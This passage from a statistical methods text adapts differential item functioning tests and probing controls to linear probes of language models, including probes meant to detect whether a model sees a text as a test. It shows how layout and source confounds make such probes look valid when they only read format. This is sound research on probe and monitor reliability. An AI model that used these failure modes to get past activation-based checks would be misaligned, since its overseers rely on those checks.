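where π_k is the share of all models that are in stratum k. Dividing β by its standard error gives the test statistic. Apart from the sign and the correction described next, this is the standardisation index with total group sizes as weights. In Example 2, β is −0.20 before the correction.

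SIBTEST corrects for measurement error in the matching score. Suppose two models both score 70 on the matching texts, but one comes from a family that averages 80 and the other from a family that averages 50. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8, the best estimates of the models' true levels are 72 and 66, because each model's error probably moved its score away from its family's average. Treating the two models as equally accurate would show DIF where there is none. SIBTEST therefore replaces the observed averages in each stratum with regression estimates. The correction matters when an analyst compares model families of different accuracy, and much less when the two groups are random halves of the same collection of models.

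Ordinary SIBTEST averages over strata, so differences in opposite directions cancel. A later version, crossing SIBTEST, estimates the level at which the difference changes direction and reverses the sign of the differences on one side of that level. Reversing the sign of the negative difference in the same way for the crossed probe in Example 1 changes −0.015 and 0.072 to 0.015 and 0.072, which raises their equally weighted average from 0.029 to 0.044.

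### The likelihood-ratio test in item response theory

Item response theory estimates each model's level θ together with the texts' parameters, whereas the other procedures take the matching variable as given. In its two-parameter form, the log odds that model j's probe fires on text i are a_i(θ_j − b_i), where b_i is the level at which the probe is equally likely to fire or not, and a_i sets how steeply the probability of firing changes with θ_j.

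To test a text for DIF, the analyst fits the model twice, once with the same a and b for both groups and once with separate values for each group. If the log-likelihood rises from −5,210.4 to −5,205.1, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × 5.3 = 10.6. Freeing two parameters gives the test two degrees of freedom, and 10.6 exceeds the 5 percent critical value of 5.99, so the text has significant DIF. Letting only b differ tests for uniform DIF, and letting a differ as well extends the test to nonuniform DIF. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* tests each item this way, using all the other items as anchors.

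Both groups must be on one scale before we can compare their parameters, as in Dhar and colleagues' comparison of languages. The likelihood-ratio test puts them on one scale by fitting both groups together, keeping the anchors' parameters equal and letting the groups' averages differ.

The size of the DIF is the area between the two groups' curves. If the curves have the same steepness, this area is the difference between their b values. If they cross, the analyst has to add up the absolute differences, since areas on opposite sides of the crossing would otherwise cancel.

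### Continuous probe scores

A linear probe produces a score, and an analyst who records only whether it fires discards information. For normally distributed scores with a cutoff in the middle, small shifts become so much harder to detect that the analyst needs about 57 percent more models. The alternative is an ordinary regression on the score s:

s = β₀ + β₁m + β₂F + β₃mF + error.

As before, β₂ measures the effect of format and β₃ measures whether that effect varies with the matching variable. Testing both coefficients together can detect either kind of DIF.

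When the texts are the respondents, m can be the label, which is 1 for a test and 0 for an ordinary request. Then β₂ is the score gap between formats among ordinary requests, and β₂ + β₃ is the gap among tests. In the additive model of activations, both gaps equal w·f, which was 0.25 for the bread request. When the item is a single text, s is the text's score on each model's probe, and m is that probe's average score on other texts. The analyst has to standardise the scores first, as in the paired set-up. Subtracting the mean from m also helps, because β₂ is the gap where m is zero.

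This regression compares only average scores, so the analyst should also compare the spread of the residuals in the two formats. Winsteps describes a related method that starts with residuals, the differences between the observed responses and those that a model without DIF predicts. An analysis of variance then tests whether the residuals depend on the group, the trait level or the two together.

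### When the same model reads both formats

A language model with fixed weights keeps no memory of earlier runs, so the same model can read both versions of a text and serve as its own control. Exam designers rarely give a student the same question twice, because the student would remember it. The two responses from one model are related, however, so treating them as if they came from separate respondents gives the wrong standard error.

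For fired and not-fired responses, the right test is McNemar's, which is the Mantel-Haenszel test with each model as its own stratum. Only models whose response changes with format affect the result. Suppose that 100 models read both versions of the text in Example 2, and that the totals are again 49 for the plain version and 69 for the template. If 25 probes fire only on the template and 5 only on the plain version, then

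chi-square = (|25 − 5| − 1)²/(25 + 5) = 12.0.

This is higher than the 8.8 from 200 models in separate groups because each model's two responses are similar. If the responses were unrelated within each stratum, about 31 probes would fire only on the template and 11 only on the plain version, and the statistic would be about 8.4.

For continuous scores, the analyst subtracts each model's plain score from its template score and tests whether the average difference is zero. The analyst then regresses the differences on m to test for nonuniform DIF. With 100 models, a standard deviation of 1 in each format and a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores, the standard error of the average difference is 0.063. With two separate groups of 100 models, one per format, it would be 0.141. The analyst still has to subtract the average shift of the other texts to find out whether this text is unusual.

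### How many models or texts

In a 2009 simulation by Scott and colleagues, cited by Winsteps, detecting moderate uniform DIF in questions with four response categories required 300 respondents per group on a two-question scale and 200 on longer scales. Detecting nonuniform DIF required considerably more. Winsteps infers that questions with only two possible responses need around 1,000 per group. Zwick thought ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it improved its flagging rules.

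Based on the standard error in Example 2, testing a text like that one would require about 210 models per format for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true delta of 1.5 at the 5 percent significance level, and about 470 for a true delta of 1. Sample size is much less of a problem when texts are the respondents.

For small samples, Winsteps recommends dropping significance tests and looking only at effect size. This is risky when there are many texts to check. With 30 models per format, the standard error of delta would be about 1.4, and about 29 percent of texts without DIF would have an estimate above 1.5 or below -1.5. When models are scarce, it would be better to pair the formats or use continuous scores.

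### Testing hundreds of texts

A 5 percent significance level produces about 20 false alarms among 400 sound texts. *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias* tested 2,773 questions from a postgraduate exam for differences by sex and again by ethnicity. Without a correction, about 278 of the 5,546 tests would have been significant by chance. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* likewise warns that when only about 5 percent of items are flagged, many of the flags may be false.

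The effect-size marks do little to screen out false alarms when the sample is small. With a standard error of 0.77, any significant delta is larger than 1.5, so none of the 20 false alarms would be small enough for class A. Under the one-sided rule, about 19 would be in class B and one in class C. Cichrová and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations. In samples of up to 200, they classified 4 percent of the items without DIF as having large DIF and only 1 percent as having negligible or moderate DIF. In samples of 10,000, false alarms were more frequent but negligible in size.

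The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 400 texts, the level becomes 0.000125, so the text in Example 2 would need a chi-square of 14.7 to be significant, but its chi-square is only 8.8. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It tests the smallest p-value at the Bonferroni level, the next smallest at the original level divided by 399, and so on until a test fails.

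The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged texts, which suits a search that ends with someone reading those texts. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank/400, and flags that text and all those ranked before it. The text in Example 2 has a p-value of 0.0031, so the procedure would flag it if at least 25 of the 400 texts had p-values that low. Whether a text is flagged can therefore depend on how many other texts are faulty.

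*Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* describes another approach, which is to split the data at random and use one half to confirm the results from the other. Splitting the 200 models in Example 2 would leave 50 per format in each half and raise the standard error to about 1.1. The paper also suggests that researchers who don't correct for the number of tests should present their findings as tentative.

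Statistical corrections don't show which effects are large enough to matter. *Ordinal measurement invariance of three retained GAEU-1 dimensions*, a study of a questionnaire for university students in Chile and Ecuador, found significant differential item functioning (DIF) in eight of 15 items after correcting for multiple testing. No item reached the chosen effect-size threshold of 0.02, but the largest effect was 0.0103, so a threshold of 0.01 would have flagged one item.

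### Revising the cut-offs

A text's DIF class can depend on which effect-size cutoffs the analyst uses. For logistic regression, a common measure is ΔR², the gain in Nagelkerke's R² (a measure of fit from 0 to 1) when the analyst adds format to the model. In Example 2, ΔR² is 0.055. Under cutoffs proposed in 1997, moderate DIF starts at 0.13 and large DIF at 0.26, so the text's DIF would be negligible. Under cutoffs from 2001, which are 0.035 for moderate and 0.07 for large, it would be moderate.

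Cichrová and colleagues argue that analysts should replace such cutoffs because the cutoffs came from small simulations or no systematic check. They simulated 1,008 combinations of sample size, test length and other conditions, with 1,000 datasets each. They kept the delta cutoffs of 1 and 1.5 and chose cutoffs for the other measures that agree with these.

| Measure | Type of DIF | Old marks (moderate, large) | Revised marks | Sample size for revised marks |
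|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel delta | Uniform | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 | Any |
| Standardisation index, equal weights | Uniform | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.075, 0.104 | Any |
| Standardisation index, group-size weights | Uniform | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.084, 0.116 | Any |
| SIBTEST | Uniform | 0.059, 0.088 | 0.085, 0.122 | At least 500 |
| Crossing SIBTEST | Nonuniform | 0.059, 0.088 | 0.066, 0.112 | At least 1,000 |
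| Logistic regression ΔR² | Uniform | 0.035, 0.07 | 0.010, 0.021 | Any |
| Logistic regression ΔR² | Nonuniform | 0.035, 0.07 | 0.002, 0.008 | At least 500 |

The standardisation cutoffs in the table apply to differences predicted by a logistic regression, not to raw percentages. (For equal weights, the article's text gives the upper cutoff as 0.116, not 0.104.) The revision leaves both verdicts in Example 1 unchanged but reclassifies the ΔR² of the text in Example 2 from moderate to large, which agrees with its delta.

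In the simulations, the revised cutoffs raised the share of items that ΔR² classified correctly from 27 to 63 percent for uniform DIF and from 9 to 42 percent for nonuniform DIF. Much of the remaining error came from significance tests that missed real DIF. Logistic regression missed 24 percent of the items with uniform DIF and 47 percent of those with nonuniform DIF, while crossing SIBTEST missed 42 percent of the items with nonuniform DIF. A test that can in principle detect nonuniform DIF may therefore still miss it often.

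These gains are partly built in, because Cichrová and colleagues defined the correct class by marks they had derived from delta's own 1 and 1.5. The results show that the measures now agree better with delta, but not that 1 and 1.5 are the right marks. The measures can also still disagree. Under the revised marks, an item about difficulty sleeping in a survey of 180,553 adolescents had large DIF by delta, moderate DIF by ΔR² and negligible DIF by the standardisation index with total weights.

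The simulation also resembled an exam, with normally distributed ability and items of mostly medium difficulty. A useful probe should fire on nearly all the tests and very few of the ordinary requests, so its firing rates are often near 0 or 100 percent. A delta of 1.5 raises a firing rate of 50 percent to 65 percent, but a rate of 5 percent only to 9 percent. On ordinary requests, that smaller increase would still nearly double the number of false alarms, so a developer who has to review every alarm might reasonably base the threshold on that number instead.

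## Anchor texts and complete confounding

Differential item functioning (DIF) procedures compare cases that are equal on the trait, but analysts can't observe the trait directly. When models are the respondents, analysts usually judge whether two probes are equally ready to fire by how they classify the other texts. If a format also shifts how the probes classify those texts, the comparison uses the wrong baseline. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, notes that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure implicitly assumes that all remaining items are free of DIF.

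### How sound texts come to look faulty

Suppose an analyst compares probes from two model families on ten texts, eight of which use a four-option template and two of which are plain. Apart from the template's effect, probes from the two families are equally likely to fire. The template raises the log odds of firing by 1 in the focal family and has no effect in the reference family. The true shifts are therefore 1 for the templated texts and 0 for the plain ones.

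The analyst doesn't know that the families are equally ready to fire, so the zero point has to be set another way. A simple option is to set the average shift to zero. The true average is 0.8, so the templated texts appear shifted by +0.2 and the plain ones by −0.8, which are magnitudes of 0.47 and 1.88 in delta units. The eight templated texts, which are faulty, therefore fall in class A, and with enough models the two plain texts, which are sound, fall in class C.

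Leaving each text out of its own matching score hardly helps. If the analyst compares each text's shift with the average of the other nine, the templated texts score +0.22 and the plain ones −0.89.

Collecting more responses doesn't help either, as Wallin and Huang show with one line of algebra. If an analyst adds a constant c to the focal group's trait level and subtracts ac from each item's DIF, the log odds stay the same:

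a(θ + c) + d + (δ − ac) = aθ + d + δ.

With a = 1 and c = 1, "the template raises eight texts by 1" becomes "the focal family fires more readily by 1, and two plain texts are 1 too low". Both descriptions fit every possible set of responses equally well, so the analyst needs an assumption to choose between them.

### Remedies and their assumptions

The table shows several remedies applied to the ten texts, assuming that all ten separate the models equally sharply and that there are enough models to ignore sampling error.

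| Method | Assumption | Eight templated texts | Two plain texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average set to zero | Shifts in opposite directions cancel | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Plain text as anchor | The anchor has no DIF | +1 | 0 |
| Templated text as anchor | The anchor has no DIF | 0 | −1 |
| Purification | The first round flags the faulty texts | 0 | −1 |
| Sparsity penalty | The total amount of DIF is small | 0 | −1 |
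| Robust scaling | The most common shift is the real group difference | 0 | −1 |

Only the plain anchor gives the right answer.

One sound anchor is enough to fix the zero point if the DIF is uniform, but several give more precise estimates. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated a 25-item test in which ten items had small DIF. With 500 respondents, a likelihood-ratio test using one correct anchor separated faulty from sound items with an AUROC of 0.853. Using five anchors raised the AUROC to 0.917, and going from five to ten added almost nothing.

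Evidence that an anchor is sound has to come from outside the responses. Choosing the items whose difficulty ranks are most stable, as Dhar and colleagues did for languages, would favour the templated texts here, because those eight move together and each can change places only with the two plain texts. But a probe builder can see templates by reading the texts. Plain texts that someone has read and found unremarkable are therefore reasonable anchors, although they may contain some other feature that the families respond to differently.

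In **purification**, the analyst starts with all the items as anchors, removes those the analysis flags, and repeats until the set stops changing. In the example, the first round removes the two plain texts. The average of the remaining eight shifts is 1, so the second round places the templated texts at exactly zero and the procedure stops with the wrong result. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022) cites simulations in which two-stage purification no longer controlled its false-alarm rate once about a quarter of the items had DIF in the same direction.

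**Methods with a sparsity penalty** fit all the DIF effects at once and penalise their total size, which sets many of them to zero. Among descriptions that fit equally well, they select the one with the least DIF. For the ten texts, the absolute shifts add up to 8 in the true description, 3.2 when the average shift is set to zero, and 2 when the shift is attributed to the plain texts. These methods therefore select the last description instead of the true one.

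Chen and colleagues give the reverse of this example, with eight sound items and two shifted by 1. The smallest total is again 2, and here it belongs to the true description. They prove that minimising the total gives the right zero point whenever more than half the items are sound and all items discriminate equally. If the sharpest item discriminates twice as strongly as the weakest, more than two thirds must be sound for the guarantee to hold.

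Their method also did well in simulations where 14 of the 25 items had DIF. With small effects and 500 respondents, its AUROC was 0.936, compared with 0.802 for an ordinary sparsity penalty. But eight of the 14 effects were positive and six negative, so they largely cancelled out. A shared template is likely to push most of its texts in the same direction, so the method may not do as well there.

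Robust scaling estimates the difference between the groups separately from each item, then looks for the value on which most of these estimates agree. Halpin weights each estimate by its distance u from the current value. The weight is (1 − (u/k)²)², or zero if u exceeds the margin k, which depends on the estimate's standard error. The method then recalculates the value and the weights until they settle.

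*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) proves that with enough respondents the result converges to the most common item estimate. If the faulty items all share one shift, they must make up fewer than half of the items. If every faulty item has a different shift, two sound items are enough, because only their value occurs twice. The sample must be large enough to make the standard errors much smaller than the differences between shifts. The text tested on 200 models in the Mantel-Haenszel example had a standard error of 0.33 in log odds, too large to separate a shift of 0.3 from zero.

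Halpin compared robust scaling with Mantel-Haenszel, a likelihood-ratio test and a sparsity penalty. The simulated test had 16 items and 500 respondents per group, and every faulty item had the same shift. Robust scaling kept false alarms at an acceptable level until seven items were faulty, while the other methods deteriorated earlier. Halpin also argues informally that, without outside information, no method can identify the faulty items once they make up half the test. When exactly half the items share a shift, swapping the "sound" and "faulty" labels fits the data equally well, and neither group is a majority.

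**Comparing items in pairs.** The difference between two items' shifts doesn't depend on the zero point, at least when the items discriminate equally. Among the 45 pairs in the example, the shifts differ by 1 in the 16 pairs that combine a templated text with a plain one, and are equal in the other 29. The comparison correctly divides the texts into a group of eight and a group of two, but it doesn't show which group is sound. For probe texts, this division may still be the most useful result, because an analyst who reads both groups will see that the texts in only one of them have four lettered options.

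Exam designers can often assume that most questions are sound, because they write and review questions individually. Probe builders often apply one template to hundreds of texts, which can produce the widespread DIF in one direction that these methods handle worst. Wallin and Huang list this kind of DIF as an unsolved problem. They recommend that analysts report when reasonable assumptions lead to different lists of faulty items, instead of choosing the version that fits best.

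Giving the same models both versions of each text avoids much of the problem, provided the rewriting preserves the concept. Each model and its probe stay the same between the two readings, so the analyst can use the raw changes in score without setting their average to zero. In the focal family, all ten texts would score 1 higher in the template than in plain form.

### When nobody recorded the source

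If the source of each text is unknown, the analyst can't form a reference group and a focal group. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (Wallin, Chen and Moustaki, 2023) estimates the groups and the faulty items together. In its model, each respondent belongs to a hidden class with its own distribution of ability, and each item can be easier or harder for that class. A sparsity penalty keeps most of these differences in difficulty at zero.

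They simulated tests in which 40 percent of the items had DIF. With two classes, the method found about 95 percent or more of those items and flagged no others. It was less accurate at assigning respondents to classes, misplacing 8 to 26 percent of them on 25-item tests and 7 to 18 percent on 50-item tests. The lowest error rates are less impressive than they look, because they come from simulations where the smaller class held only 10 percent of respondents, so putting everyone in the larger class would have misplaced only 10 percent.

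The method also flagged the last seven of 26 questions on a university mathematics test that 3,000 students had taken. It put 26 percent of the students in a second class, for whom all seven questions were harder. These students had probably run out of time. An earlier study had reached a similar conclusion using a second version of the test, in which some of the same questions came earlier.

The method would need the several-probes set-up, with dozens of probes for one concept, to sort probe texts by source. If the probes all responded equally to the source, the model could treat one source as having more of the concept.

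Sometimes the analyst has recorded length and layout but doesn't know which differences matter. For this case, Wallin and Huang describe tree methods that search the recorded features for splits where items start to behave differently. The significance tests have to account for the number of splits tried.

### Matching on human ratings

An analyst can avoid this circularity by matching texts on human ratings of how strongly each one expresses the concept, because those ratings don't depend on any probe. If a probe scores templated texts higher than plain texts with the same rating, the difference is evidence of DIF, provided the ratings are accurate.

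Even random errors in the ratings can make a perfect probe look faulty. Suppose there are 1,000 templated texts, of which 800 are tests, and 1,000 plain texts, of which 200 are tests. The raters misjudge 10 percent of texts at random. Among the templated texts rated "not a test", 80 are really tests and 180 are not, so a perfect probe fires on 31 percent. Among the plain texts rated "not a test", 20 are really tests and 720 are not, so it fires on 3 percent. The gap among texts rated "test" is also 28 points, so the standardisation index is 0.28, far above the threshold for large DIF.

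Using the majority verdict of three independent raters cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent and the gap to about 10 points, still about the level of large DIF. Balancing the texts works better. If half the texts in each format are tests, a perfect probe fires on 10 percent of the texts rated "not a test" in either format, so the gap disappears.

Raters may also respond to the format. If four lettered options raise the ratings as much as they raise the probe's scores, matching on the ratings hides the DIF completely. The analyst could show raters every text in the same plain layout. This works for a concept such as deception, but not for "being tested" if its definition counts the layout as evidence.

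### Complete confounding

If every test has four options and every ordinary request is a chat message, even perfect ratings of the concept can't separate its effect from that of the format. Matching on the concept leaves one stratum with only templated texts and another with only plain ones. In the Mantel-Haenszel formula, AD and BC are then zero in both strata, so the odds ratio is 0/0. In a regression, the label and format columns are identical, so only the sum of their effects can be estimated.

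Removing format from the activations before training the probe fails less visibly than those procedures, because it produces a number that looks like a finding. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether the open model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. The study took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks and labelled each problem by its benchmark: deduction for LogiQA 2.0, induction for ARC-Challenge, and abduction (choosing the best explanation for some observations) for αNLI.

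A linear probe on the last input token classified the reasoning type with 100 percent accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each activation from the problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was about 33.5 percent accurate, close to the 33.3 percent expected from guessing, so they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

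That conclusion doesn't follow, because source and reasoning type are the same variable in this dataset. Write the activation of a problem from benchmark k as

h = base + c_k + f_k + noise,

where c_k is the contribution of its reasoning type and f_k that of its format. A regression on source estimates the average activation for each benchmark, which is base + c_k + f_k. Subtracting it removes c_k along with f_k. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the estimates slightly, so a small remainder may survive.) Once all three classes have the same average, the best logistic regression on the full dataset gives every direction a weight of zero.

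The accuracy would therefore fall to chance whether the original probe had tracked reasoning, format or both. Suppose the three sets had been French, German and Greek texts, each from its own collection. Removing information about the collection would also have reduced a language probe to guessing, even if the model represented the languages clearly.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing source may remove real signal. They suggest a milder test that removes only option count and response length, but did not run it. That test couldn't settle the question either. LogiQA and ARC problems both have four options, and a probe restricted to those two benchmarks was still almost perfectly accurate. It could be separating them by vocabulary or by reasoning. Removing response length could also remove real signal, since a model that reasons differently may well write longer or shorter answers.

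One reported figure appears to be wrong. Sahoo and colleagues say that a classifier using only the number of options reached 33.3 percent accuracy, which they describe as partial separation, although it is no better than guessing. The αNLI problems have two options and the other 500 problems have four, so a classifier that labeled every two-option problem "abductive" and every four-option problem "deductive" would get 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7 percent. A classifier would score 33.3 percent if the recorded number of options were the same for every problem, so the data or code may have contained an error.

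The study has two other kinds of evidence that don't depend on the regression. For the first, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types and assigned each answer to the closest one. The assigned type matched the benchmark's label 42.5 percent of the time, which they interpret as a largely uniform way of reasoning. But with about 750 answers, 42.5 percent is around five standard errors above chance, so the answers differ somewhat between benchmarks. That difference could come from subject matter. The match could be low because the descriptions are crude, or because the labels are, since ARC questions, for example, may involve several types of reasoning.

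The second is a steering experiment, in which they shifted the model's activations in the direction from one type's average to another's as it answered. They used at most 15 problems that the model had previously got wrong. Steering corrected 40.0 percent of them, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286. With 15 problems, the difference between 40.0 and 31.7 percent is little more than one problem, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Even a model with distinct types of reasoning would not necessarily solve a problem when pushed toward a different type.

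The study gives good reason to doubt that the 100 percent accuracy shows that the model represents types of reasoning. But it doesn't establish the claim in its title that the probe detects only format.

### Each format at each level of the concept

Fixing complete confounding requires changing the texts so that each format occurs at each level of the concept. A set of texts about being tested, for example, needs both tests and ordinary requests in each layout. For the reasoning study, this would mean including both two-option and four-option problems for each type of reasoning. A writer could add two wrong explanations to an αNLI problem or remove two wrong answers from a LogiQA problem.

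The rule applies to source as well as layout. Devbunova's crossed data included both layouts for each purpose, but all the ordinary requests came from one collection and all the evaluations from others. At least one source has to supply texts at every level of the concept. Sahoo and colleagues propose doing a version of this in future work by probing for subtypes of reasoning within a single benchmark such as LogiQA.

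A few texts whose layout doesn't match their label make it possible to estimate the effect of format, but not precisely. If layout agrees with the label in 95 percent of each class, the standard error of the layout's effect is about 2.3 times as large as in a balanced set of the same size. At 99 percent agreement, it is five times as large as in the balanced set. In a set of 400 texts, 99 percent agreement means that the estimate depends on four texts, and one bad rewrite among them could determine the result.

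Some combinations of concept and format are hard to write. For example, a test written as a casual message has to be recognisable as a test from something other than its layout, such as a remark that the writer is comparing chatbots. If nobody can write a convincing text for one of the combinations, the format may be part of the analyst's definition of the concept, and that definition needs to be reconsidered before anyone collects more texts.

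## Control tasks and random directions

Writing texts for every combination of format and concept takes a lot of work. Many researchers use an easier check and measure how well the probe does when its labels or direction are random. If it does much better with the real labels or direction, the activations contain something that predicts the labels, but this could be format rather than the concept.

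### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this check for probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. The probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each distinct word, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. If "bread" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every training and test sentence. A probe can't infer such a tag from grammar. It has to recognise the word and memorise its tag, so it can beat chance only on words that occurred in training.

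Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives both in percent. The multilayer probes are small neural networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, unless the table lists a different number.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
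| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of ten units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The multilayer probes beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 points on the random ones, so their small advantage on the real tags may come from memorising words. Shrinking the probes raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training and was then the usual way to limit such probes, didn't raise selectivity.

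Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two ELMo layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because it can identify words more easily there.

Word identity is a shortcut in this experiment, much as format is for a probe text, because it predicts the part of speech well but is a different property. The control task is sensitive to this shortcut because its random tags also depend on word identity. Random labels are sensitive to format in the same way only if they depend on format.

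### Description length

The gap in accuracy depends on the probe's size and training. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) repeated the experiment on ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context. A probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3 percent on the random tags and 93.7 percent on the real ones.

They proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

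L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next block of labels | activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, the later blocks are cheap.

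On the embedding layer, the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, although accuracy was higher for the random tags. On the next layer up, the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the embedding layer. Accuracy was higher on the random task in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

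### From words to whole texts

Researchers still use selectivity in its original form for words. Wang and colleagues, for example, track it for 12 linguistic concepts over the training of two Pythia models. But its interpretation has drawn objections. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which uses a prompt as the probe, reports 74.5 percent accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. Such a small gap would usually mean that the prompt is an unselective probe, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a random task can only come from the probe. The objection seems right, because a random tag depends on the word and the activations encode the word.

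For probes that classify whole texts, researchers usually shuffle the labels among the texts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives each sequence the labels of another and repeats the shuffle ten times. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes scored between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, and the probes trained on the true labels scored at least 99.97 percent. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three controls: shuffled labels, a random projection of the activations, and a classifier given only the characters of the text.

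Shuffling the labels of whole texts changes what selectivity means. When individual words are labelled, a word such as "bread" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can reuse a memorised tag. But a held-out text occurs only once, and its random label can't be predicted from the training set. If the labels are balanced, any probe's control accuracy is therefore about 50 percent, and selectivity is the ordinary accuracy minus 50. The shuffle can still expose a mistake in the procedure, such as a test set that rewards guessing the more common label. Measuring how much a probe can memorise requires its accuracy on the training texts with shuffled labels.

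### Why a probe that reads format passes

Suppose a held-out set has 200 tests and 200 ordinary requests, and that 190 of the tests and 10 of the requests have the four-option layout. One probe detects only the layout. Another detects only the concept and misclassifies 5 percent of the texts for reasons unrelated to the layout.

| Labels | Layout probe | Concept probe |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 95% | 95% |
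| Shuffled over all texts, with a new probe | 50% | 50% |
| Selectivity | 45 points | 45 points |

After the shuffle, about 100 of the 200 four-option texts are labeled as tests, so the layout no longer predicts the label. The layout probe and the concept probe both pass because each depends on a property that matches the real labels and not the random ones. Devbunova's standard probe, which sorted texts by layout, would have a selectivity of nearly 50 points, about the highest possible.

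The layout probe would also do well on description length. Once a probe has learned to use a layout that agrees with the label 95 percent of the time, encoding each label takes about 0.29 bits, or about 115 bits for 400 texts, compared with 400 bits for random labels. A layout is also easy to learn from a few examples, which shortens the code further.

A drop in accuracy under random labels shows that the real labels follow some pattern in the activations, but a superficial pattern would produce the same drop. Some recent descriptions of the method overlook this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the target property. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) takes the drop as a sign that the probe relies on a meaningful mapping and not a superficial one.

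A different shuffle can expose the layout probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so position predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicts the real ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, so they must use something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

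For probe texts, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels within each format. In the example, the four-option texts would still have 190 test labels and ten request labels, but on different texts. A new probe trained on the shuffled labels could score 95 percent by using the layout, so the layout probe's selectivity would fall from 45 points to zero. The concept probe's selectivity would also fall to zero, because its accuracy is no higher. This is a weakness of measuring accuracy on such an unbalanced set. Computing AUROC separately within each layout avoids it, since the layout probe would score 0.5 and the concept probe much higher. If format and concept are completely confounded, shuffling within a format changes nothing, and no probe can pass this control.

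### A probe for the format itself

A researcher can also train a second probe on the same texts, with the format as its label. This probe will rarely fail, because the template is part of the model's input and the activations probably contain clear traces of it. Its success shows only that the concept probe could use the format. If it does fail at the layer where the concept probe works, the concept probe is unlikely to depend on that format, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

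The similarity between the two probes' directions depends on the texts. In the additive model, with c for the concept and f for the layout, the example above gives a concept direction of c + 0.9f and a format direction of f + 0.9c. If c and f are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between these directions is 0.99. The two probes are almost the same, and their similarity doesn't show which property either one detects. In a balanced set, the directions would be c and f, with a cosine of zero.

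When both formats occur with both labels, it is simpler to test the concept probe's own scores. Klein measures how well the score s separates the two values of an unwanted property N among texts with the same label t:

leak = ½ Σ_t |AUROC(s → N | T = t) − 0.5|.

A score that depends only on the concept has a leak of zero. The mixture T + 0.25N has a leak of 0.5, the maximum, because the layout determines the order of the texts within each label. Without noise, T + 0.01N would also have a leak of 0.5. The leak can therefore show that a score depends on format, but it is a poor guide to how much.

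Klein also tested whether such measures help a researcher choose a better probe. In one experiment, the probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, and gender agreed with occupation in 90 percent of the training texts. On Qwen2.5-7B, 65 of the 70 standard probes were statistically as accurate as the best one, yet changing only the subject's gender moved their scores by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between the occupations. The probe with the highest AUROC on development data moved by 22 percent. Klein then chose by AUROC on the texts where gender and occupation disagreed, such as biographies of male nurses. This reduced the movement to 13 percent, or to 3 percent when he added probes from which he had removed the gender direction, and barely changed accuracy.

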